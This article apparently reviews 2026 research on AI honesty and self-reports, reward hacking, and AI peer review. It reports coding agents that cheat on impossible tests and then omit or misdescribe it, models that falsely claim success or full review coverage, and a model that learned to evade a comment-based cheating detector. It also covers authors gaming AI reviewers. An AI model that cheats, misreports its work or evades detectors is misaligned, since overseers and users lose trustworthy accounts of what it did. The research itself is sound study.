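OpenAI hopes that a model will be honest in a separate confession even if it has learned to be dishonest in the main task. Marks's group tried several ways to train models to use a section of the reply reserved for honest statements. None worked better than making the model more honest in general, and the reserved section contained the same lies as the ordinary replies.

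Asking for a separate report may not be enough either. In the case study *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026), a prompt asked for a structured self-report in the same reply as the main answer, and the report mirrored the answer's prose.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest reporter in a separate adapter, a small set of extra weights that stays off while the model works and turns on for the report. Training the reporter therefore can't change how the model does the task. OpenAI's method rewards answers and confessions separately but trains the same weights for both, so confession training could still affect the answers.

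A model that confesses readily also has to avoid confessing to things it didn't do. In a test from *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B confessed to four traits it hadn't been trained to have, such as inventing citations, on 17.5–20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on 0–2.5%. Some of Llama's confessions may have been true, since ordinary language models do sometimes invent citations.

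### When nobody rewards the admission

Much reinforcement learning on mathematics and code rewards only correct results. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) studied how such training affects a model that already reports its failures. Their main task was an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must use each of four given numbers once to reach a target. For example, it can make 18 from 2, 3, 5 and 7 with 2 × 3 + 5 + 7.

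Researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model 20 times with the same procedure. The trained models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted varied much more, from 26% to 90%. The average admission rate fell only slightly, from 68% before training to 63% after it, because the rate rose in ten runs and fell in the other ten. Training therefore changed how often the models admitted failure, but not in a consistent direction.

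Tiny differences in training were enough to produce this spread:

| What differed between runs | Failures admitted | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed (20 runs) | 26–90% | 34–49% |
| How the computer grouped the same calculations (6 versions) | 19–85% | 33–46% |
| Random sampling in the second half of training (10 runs) | 11–88% | Varied much less |

In the second row, the calculations were mathematically identical, and only the rounding differed. Repeating a run with the same grouping gave exactly the same result all five times. The last row comes from the most extreme of eight such tests, so it overstates the typical effect.

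Feng and colleagues found the same instability with a harmless phrase, "Thanks for the question". When training gave no rule for when to write it, its frequency ranged from 0% to 90% across runs. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to write it, 19 of 20 trained models followed the rule perfectly. The reward pushes a model's problem-solving in a consistent direction, but it puts no such pressure on habits that don't affect the reward.

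They also tested whether training was accidentally penalizing admissions of failure. When an answer fails, the training program lowers the probability of everything in the reply, including any sentence that admits the failure. Excluding that sentence from the penalty raised disclosure by an average of 19 percentage points in three pairs of runs. Larger tests didn't show that this reliably made disclosure rates more similar across runs, so the penalty may lower disclosure without explaining why it varies so much.

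In the main task, models nearly always reached a point in the reply where they could have begun to report a failure. Inserting the paragraph break that usually came before a report made admissions more frequent and more consistent. Also adding a message that the answer was wrong did not make them any more consistent. This suggests that models often had trouble starting the report, but Feng and colleagues caution that it doesn't show whether a model that stayed silent had recognised its error.

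Some of the models claimed success instead of staying silent. These false claims followed 9–28% of failures in the 1.5-billion-parameter runs and 2–59% in 19 runs of a 7-billion-parameter model.

### Keeping an old habit in place

Feng and colleagues' remedy is anchoring, which penalises the model for drifting from its starting behaviour on failed but properly formatted answers. On the arithmetic puzzle, anchoring cut the standard deviation of the disclosure rate from 19 percentage points to 9, but it also lowered the solve rate by roughly 6 points. Slower learning accounts for part of the reduction in standard deviation, since unanchored models at the same skill level had a standard deviation of 14 points.

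Results were better with the 7-billion-parameter model. The standard deviation fell from 28 points to 9, and the share of puzzles solved rose by 7 points. The share of failures followed by silence fell from 21% to 2%, but false claims of success fell only from 27% to 14%.

Anchoring preserves whatever habit the model starts with, so it would also help preserve a habit of hiding failures. Rewarding admissions directly doesn't have this drawback, but it can't reinforce an admission that the model has stopped producing. Asking the model for a confession every time avoids that problem. The instability may be limited to some models, since smaller tests with Gemma and Phi didn't show such a large spread.

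### Penalties based on self-reports

Penalising the cheating that a model confesses to could teach it to deny cheating instead of avoiding it.

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a penalty that a model can't escape by denying that it cheated. The training program shows a coding model its finished files, adds the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and fills in the answer "Yes", so the model doesn't choose what to report. A "self-report probe" then reads the model's internal activity at that "Yes" and scores from 0 to 1 how likely the model is to have cheated.

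The model earned 1 for passing the visible tests, minus a weight λ times the probe's score. A cheat that gets the highest score therefore earns 1 − λ, while an honest failure earns about 0. Unless λ is above 1, getting caught can still pay at least as well as failing honestly. The results with Qwen3-8B after up to 120 training steps reflect this:

| Weight of the penalty | Passing solutions that cheated | Attempts that passed honestly |
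|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 53% | 17% |
| 1 | 39% | 21% |
| 10 | 4% | 29% |

The prompt told the model to pass the tests "by any means necessary", so the 82% doesn't measure how often models cheat in ordinary use.

A weak penalty didn't become more effective with time. In longer runs at a weight of 1, 51% of passing solutions involved cheating under the self-report penalty. With HackTrace, which reads the model's internal activity while it writes the code, the share was 0%. But HackTrace did worse than the self-report probe at a weight of 0.5. At a weight of 10, both kept cheating rare.

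Jiang and colleagues also tried a penalty based on the words in the finished files. The model learned to write shortcuts with almost no comments, and the detector's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.14, far worse than guessing. A confession is also text the model controls, so a penalty on confessions could fail in the same way.

### What agents tell users

Users mostly read the report an agent writes by default. Researchers can check whether the agent had detected a problem missing from its report by comparing the report with the agent's reasoning or with a record of its actions.

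*Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) gave 14 models mechanics problems that a false premise made impossible. In one, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but not pull it down. According to a gauge reading in the problem, the beam's left end moves down, but the other data imply that it lifts by 3.49 mm. Each reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve".

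Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted the reading and based its answer on it. Claude Sonnet 5 considered the reading but wrongly took it as proof that the end had stayed down. Claude Fable 5.1 noted the contradiction, ignored the gauge and solved the corrected problem, but still marked the original "solved".

Fable's behaviour was typical of how three recent models failed. They failed to reject 12 of 90 impossible problems, and in 11 of those 12 replies they named the flaw, answered a corrected version of the problem and reported "solved". A person who read the whole reply would have seen the warning, but a program that read only the status would have missed it.

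Three of four retested models rejected significantly more impossible problems when they were offered the label "flawed" instead of "cannot solve" and asked for an explanation. However, three of the four also solved fewer valid problems.

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) studied agents that knowingly broke the rules. Each of their 20 coding tasks had one test that contradicted the specification, so no honest solution could pass every test. Five of the seven models cheated, in a total of 467 episodes. Two AI judges agreed that the agent recognised the conflict in its reasoning in 97% of these episodes, but explained it clearly in its report in only 30%.

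| Model | Episodes with cheating | Explained the conflict clearly | Knew but didn't disclose it | Misrepresented the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 18% | 31% | 15% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 36% | 19% | 14% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 29% | 17% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0% | 82% | 53% |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 84% | 0% | 0% |

The column for undisclosed conflicts counts both reports that omitted the conflict and reports that misrepresented it. Many of the remaining reports described the special behaviour vaguely, for example as a "compatibility value", and did not disclose that it broke the specification. Others stated only that all tests passed, which was true but left out why they passed.

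Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated on these tasks, and they reported the contradictory test in 238 of 240 episodes. The other models stopped cheating when Ozer and Nti added an instruction to follow the specification, leave the bad test failing and explain the conflict. The instruction also included an assurance that reporting such a conflict was acceptable, so the experiment can't show how much of the change came from that assurance.

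An agent may also fail to mention cheating because nobody asked. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) ran three Claude models on similar tasks, and this time Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 22% of the impossible ones. Each run ended as soon as the agent submitted passing code. Sonnet and Opus cheated 52 times and never mentioned it, mostly because they had written nothing to the user. When Ghosh then asked for a final report on what the agent had changed, why, and what the user should know, the agents disclosed all 55 cheats, including three by Haiku.

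Asking models to describe their work doesn't always reveal their failures. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026), 12 models reviewed sets of files and explained how they had scoped the review. Nothing in the prompts encouraged lying, and all the files fitted within each model's input limit. The agents left at least one file unopened in 68% of runs. In 53% of these incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed full coverage. In 28% it didn't mention the gap, and in 20% it admitted it.

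Rates of silence and false claims varied separately across models. When its review was incomplete, Grok-4.6 said nothing about the gap 66% of the time and falsely claimed full coverage 10% of the time. Claude Opus 5 was never silent about the gap, but it falsely claimed full coverage 59% of the time. Measuring only false claims would therefore make Grok look much better than counting silence as well.

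These agents may not have known their claims were false. They had a record of which files they had opened, but they may not have checked it before writing the report. Their false claims mislead the user either way. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

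## AI reviewers on real papers

Nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a real scientific paper, so researchers can't directly measure how many a reviewer catches. They need a proxy, such as what human reviewers wrote about the same paper or which of two reviews an editor prefers. Two studies from late 2026 used different proxies and reached seemingly contradictory conclusions.

### Eight reviewers that count as three

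*Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Mueller et al., 2026) compared AI reviews with the human record for 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences from 2021 to 2025. It used up to eight models from different families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Kimi. Individual models' scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as closely as human reviewers' scores agreed with each other.

Adding more models helped much less than adding more people would have. Together, the eight models scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers and missed 33–47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers raised. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated with each other as the human reviewers' errors were.

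A standard formula shows how correlation can have this effect. If any two reviewers' errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging the scores of n equally accurate reviewers works as well as averaging the scores of

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

reviewers whose errors are independent. Suppose ρ is 0.1 for people and 0.3 for models. Three people then count as 2.5 independent reviewers, and eight models count as 2.6. Even 100 models would count as only 3.3, fewer than five people (3.6).

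Correlation also weakens the evidence from a unanimous verdict. Suppose that 30% of papers are flawed and that each reviewer, like critic B, objects to 70% of flawed papers and 10% of sound ones. On half of the papers, the reviewers judge independently. On the other half, they all react to the same feature, such as an unfamiliar method, and give the same verdict. That shared verdict is still an objection for 70% of flawed papers and 10% of sound ones. The table gives the chance that a paper is flawed when every reviewer objects.

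| Number of reviewers | All errors independent | Shared reaction on half the papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 95% | 82% |
| 8 | Over 99.99% | 76% |

Eight independent reviewers would almost never all object to a sound paper, so a unanimous objection from them would be close to proof that the paper is flawed. If the reviewers tend to react the same way, though, a unanimous objection usually comes from that tendency and is little stronger as evidence than one reviewer's objection. Peer prediction would reward such shared reactions.

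Using models from different companies doesn't remove the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared over 350 models and found that on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random from three wrong answers would match only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their designs and developers differed.

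### Discussion, decision and six remedies

Mueller and colleagues also had the AI reviewers go through the later stages of conference review, in which authors reply and reviewers discuss the paper. After the models read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to human reviewers' ratings, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026).

Nine models then played the area chair, who decides whether to accept a paper. All nine disagreed with the conference's real decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews, compared with 5.8% when they read the human reviews. All nine accepted one rejected paper after reading its AI reviews, but a majority rejected it after reading the human ones. Part of this gap arises because the real area chairs had based their decisions on those same human reviews.

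The team tried six remedies, including using a more diverse set of models, pointing out weaknesses the reviews had missed, and discouraging conformity. None restored independent judgment while improving the panel's scores. The two goals can conflict, because an instruction to disagree may reduce correlation just by making the scores more random.

All of these results use human judgment as the standard, and human judgment is noisy. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) examined 36,464 submissions to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference, each with three human reviews. One reviewer's rating correlated at only 0.20 with the average of the other two. In a smaller sample, 16 of 20 models predicted that average better than a single human reviewer did. A model can do this without finding more flaws, simply because its ratings are less erratic than one person's.

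Judging AI reviewers against human ones can also make a good AI panel look bad. If all eight models noticed a real flaw that the human reviewers had missed and lowered their scores, Mueller and colleagues would count this as a shared error. They also count the weaknesses that the models missed without crediting the models for concerns that only they raised.

### Reviews that beat well-paid experts

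In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) found that AI reviews were better than human ones on every measure they built. They used 124 draft papers from rapidPeer, a service developed at Harvard that pays outside experts to review academics' drafts before journal submission. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each draft twice, once with the human reviewers' instructions and once with a custom prompt and web search.

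GPT-5.5 then compared the AI reviews with 134 human reviews, overall and in up to seven areas, such as methods, framing and sources. It judged each pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*). The AI review ranked higher in 87–100% of pairs, depending on the area.

Human judges also preferred the AI reviews, so the preference may not just reflect a language model's bias toward the way language models write. Turner (2026) reports in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that three former journal editors, who didn't know that AI had written any of the reviews, chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments. The AI reviews kept their advantage when King and Worthington compared only reviews of similar length, and when they rewrote the human reviews in the style of AI.

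These findings don't contradict the eight-model panel's weak performance. King and Worthington compared one AI review with one human review, and Mueller and colleagues also found that a single model did about as well as a single person. The weakness appeared only with more models. King and Worthington acknowledge they didn't measure the collective effects of switching to AI reviewers.

| | Mueller and colleagues | King and Worthington |
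|---|---|---|
| What counted as quality | Matching human scores and finding weaknesses that humans raised | Winning a judge's preference |
| A true objection that no human raised | No credit in the count of weaknesses | Credit if the judge valued it |
| A false but convincing objection | No penalty in the count of weaknesses | Might win the main comparison, but a separate check could catch it |
| A mistake shared by several reviewers | Measured | Not measured |

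In King and Worthington's main overall ranking, GPT-5.5 was given the two reviews but not the paper, so it couldn't check whether an objection was true. In a later check that included the paper, it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs. King and Worthington also checked the reviews' claims against the papers. The AI reviews made incorrect claims at about a third of the rate of the human reviews and cited no invented sources.

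This check is the best evidence that the AI reviews didn't win through convincing falsehoods. It should work well for an objection such as "the paper reports no control group", which a reader can refute by looking at the paper. It is harder to apply to "the control group is too small to support the conclusion", because experts may disagree. In *PaperCritic* (2026), three experts rated 226 points from reviews for soundness, severity and relevance to the paper's claims, and their agreement was only 0.597.

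Erz (2026) raises further doubts in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*. A language model had produced the areas on which the reviews were compared, and the editors may not have been experts on the papers' subjects. The papers were also mostly quantitative, so the result may not apply to other kinds of work.

The incentives in this experiment also differed from those at a journal. The human reviewers were paid well, could expect more work if they did well, and were told to help the author rather than judge whether the paper deserved publication. Neither they nor the model had anything to gain from a rejection. Verma (2026) points out in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that most journal and conference reviewers are unpaid and many are overburdened early-career researchers. The AI reviews might have won by even more against such reviewers.

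Helping an author also differs from deciding what to publish. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) found that an AI referee could judge a finance paper's correctness and clarity, but not its importance.

### An AI review for 22,977 papers

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) tried AI review on live submissions to its 2026 conference. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that each of the 22,977 papers in full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The system reviewed each paper in five stages, using tools to run code and search the web, and then checked its draft for unsupported claims. It cost less than $1 per paper. The AI reviews gave no score or recommendation and didn't replace any human reviewers.

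In a voluntary survey, authors and committee members rated human and AI reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. They rated AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage, 0.67 points, in identifying technical errors. But they also thought that AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points) and to contain technical errors themselves (by 0.22). The AI system may have been better than people at recognising errors, or it may just have objected more readily. We can't tell which from the survey, because nobody knows which papers had errors.

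Respondents also knew which reviews came from AI, and participation was voluntary. Authors sent in 575 responses about AI reviews, covering at most 2.5% of the papers. Authors preferred AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. They may value detailed suggestions for revision more than committee members do, since committee members have to decide which problems are serious.

Only 13.8% of reviewers and other committee members reported that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper. In the same group, 46.6% agreed that it had found concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had overlooked points a person would probably have caught.

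The conference gave every paper an AI review, so it had no comparison group and can't tell how many decisions the AI reviews changed. Withholding AI reviews from a random tenth of the papers would have provided that group.

### Hits without false alarms

Researchers can assess reviewers more accurately by testing them on papers with known errors. Ruslan Rust and colleagues tested 15 models on clinical papers that contained 14 types of methodological error. Gomenyuk (2026) reported in the Russian magazine *N + 1* that the models caught between 53% and 99% of the errors on average, compared with about 27% for human reviewers. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest rate.

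These are only hit rates. Two other models graded the reviews against a fixed answer key, so a reviewer that raised all 14 types of error about every paper would score well.

Even when researchers count a reviewer's false objections, they may count them less reliably than the errors it catches. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in papers and used a panel of models to decide which ones each review had caught. One of the researchers independently repeated this for an astrophysics paper and agreed with the panel on 127 of 132 decisions. A second panel, which identified false objections, was less reliable, but nobody checked it in a similar way.

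Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) compared three public review tools on a benchmark of 78 papers. Precision here is the share of a tool's points that counted as good. The last two columns are products of the published averages, so they are approximate.

| Tool | Points per paper | Precision | Good points | Other points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMU Paper Reviewer | 4.7 | 95.5% | 4.5 | 0.2 |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 11.1 | 59.8% | 6.6 | 4.5 |
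| OpenAIReview | 18.6 | 57.6% | 10.7 | 7.9 |

The longest list contains more than twice as many good points as CMU's, so an author with time to check every point might prefer it, but an editor who can't check them would do better with the shortest.

Some AI reviews include details that only make them look thorough. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), models described figures that the researchers had not given them. They also missed verified errors and gave inflated scores. When the researchers supplied the figures, the models gave slightly higher scores and detected fewer errors.

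### What authors can do to please an AI reviewer

Authors who want their papers accepted have a reason to learn what raises an AI reviewer's score. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* describes an easy method called paper laundering, in which an author asks a language model to rewrite the paper. An earlier version of *Stop Automating Peer Review* reports that this significantly raised AI reviewers' scores by changing the style but not the science.

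AI reviewers seem to reward confident writing. *Style over Substance?* (2026) gave them a confident and a hedged rewrite of the same paper. All the reviewers tested favoured the confident version, and the change in wording sometimes moved a paper across the acceptance threshold. Their preference for native-sounding over non-native English was much weaker and less consistent. AI reviewers could therefore favour authors who hide their uncertainty over those who state it honestly.

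Authors may also gain by understating AI's role in their research. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), three AI reviewers gave lower ratings to papers that disclosed that an AI agent planned and ran the experiments. The researchers found no such penalty when AI had only assisted.

King and Worthington suggest that journals could publish an official review prompt, according to Turner. Authors would revise their papers against it, then submit the final AI review with a letter explaining any disagreements. This could remove many real errors before an editor sees the paper, but it would also make a favourable AI review less informative. Suppose the AI reviewer approves 90% of sound papers and 20% of flawed ones. If authors get up to ten independent attempts, rewording the paper each time, nearly all sound papers will pass, but so will 89% of flawed ones. In Turner's summary, the editor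 would also read a second AI review, generated with a private prompt. That would help only if the rewording that got a paper past the first reviewer didn't also get it past the second.

AI scores also vary less than human ones. In *Who Pays for Open Review?* (2026), five models' average ratings were 4.3 to 5.6 for papers that people had rated 2.7 on a 10-point scale, and 5.7 to 6.5 for papers that people had rated 6.4. Some of the papers with low human ratings had probably drawn harsh reviewers, and even a perfect reviewer would rate those papers higher, so the models may be less lenient towards bad papers than they appear.

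### Objections that others can check

In mathematics, a critic can sometimes prove that a theorem is false by giving a counterexample. In *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), on the blog Proofs and Prompts, the mathematician Tim Gehrunger describes a study that asked GPT-6.1 Sol to find counterexamples to the main theorems of papers posted online, then verified each counterexample and classified it by severity.

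| Most serious finding | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Literal gap, but the intended meaning is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Central claim needs reworking | 6.0% | 1.5% |

A counterexample shows that an objection is true, but not that it is important. In the earlier group, the model found a counterexample for almost two-thirds of the papers, yet only about 9% of those papers had a major error. Readers still have to judge how serious the problem is, but they can start from an agreed fact. Failing to find a counterexample is weaker evidence, partly because a true theorem can have a faulty proof, which no counterexample would reveal.

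The earlier group had 39 papers with major errors, and the later group had 2. At the earlier rate, the later group would have had about eight, so the drop is probably not just chance. Gehrunger thinks a likely reason is that some authors had already checked their drafts with AI and fixed what it found. An author who does this before posting wants to find the errors, and so has little incentive to fool the reviewer.

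But Gehrunger also suggests that errors in AI-generated arguments may be harder for a model to find, in which case the papers might be no more reliable than before. Prior checking could have a similar effect, because an author who uses a model to find errors will leave behind the ones it misses, and a similar model will probably miss them too. Planting known errors in both groups of papers would help show whether the model had become less able to find them.

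### What a comment's fate tells you

Code review leaves a record of how people respond to criticism, such as the 52.7% of comments after which OpenAI's programmers changed their code. How many of those comments were valid depends on how programmers treat good and bad ones, as this calculation shows:

| Act on valid comments | Act on invalid comments | Share of comments that must be valid |
|---|---|---|
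| 90% | 10% | 53% |
| 60% | 30% | 76% |
| 60% | 50% | 27% |

All three rows produce the same 52.7%. A programmer in a hurry may ignore a valid warning about a rare failure, or accept a pointless but harmless suggestion because arguing about it would take longer. A reviewer trained on whether programmers acted on its comments might learn to make suggestions that are easy to accept.

A company could estimate the share of valid comments by having engineers examine a random sample, including comments that programmers had ignored. It could find out whether the reviewer prevents bugs by switching it off for a random set of changes and counting the bugs that appear later. Comparing teams that chose to use the reviewer with teams that didn't would be less reliable, because the teams may also differ in skill or code difficulty.

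### When human reviewers use AI too

The same problem affects studies of human reviewers who use AI. An AI detector classified about 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated, according to *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* If those reviews differ from the rest, the cause may be the AI or the kind of reviewer who has AI write the whole review. Stanford HAI's *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026) describes an experiment that avoids this problem by randomly assigning AI assistance across roughly 20,000 reviews.

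*Twice-Told Critiques* found that human reviews of the same paper have come to overlap more in what they criticise, not just in how they word it. The overlap rose even among reviews that an AI detector didn't flag. Undetected AI use could explain this, but the study can't show that it does.

*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) gives a small example of how AI could bring reviewers' ratings closer together. A paper's original reviewers rated it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four other people, all using the same AI critique, rated it 5, 5, 5 and 6. Their closer agreement may only reflect the critique they shared. One paper and four people can't establish a general effect, but if many reviewers rely on similar models, their agreement will also become weaker evidence. Agreement between AI and human reviewers may then rise even if neither gets better at finding flaws.
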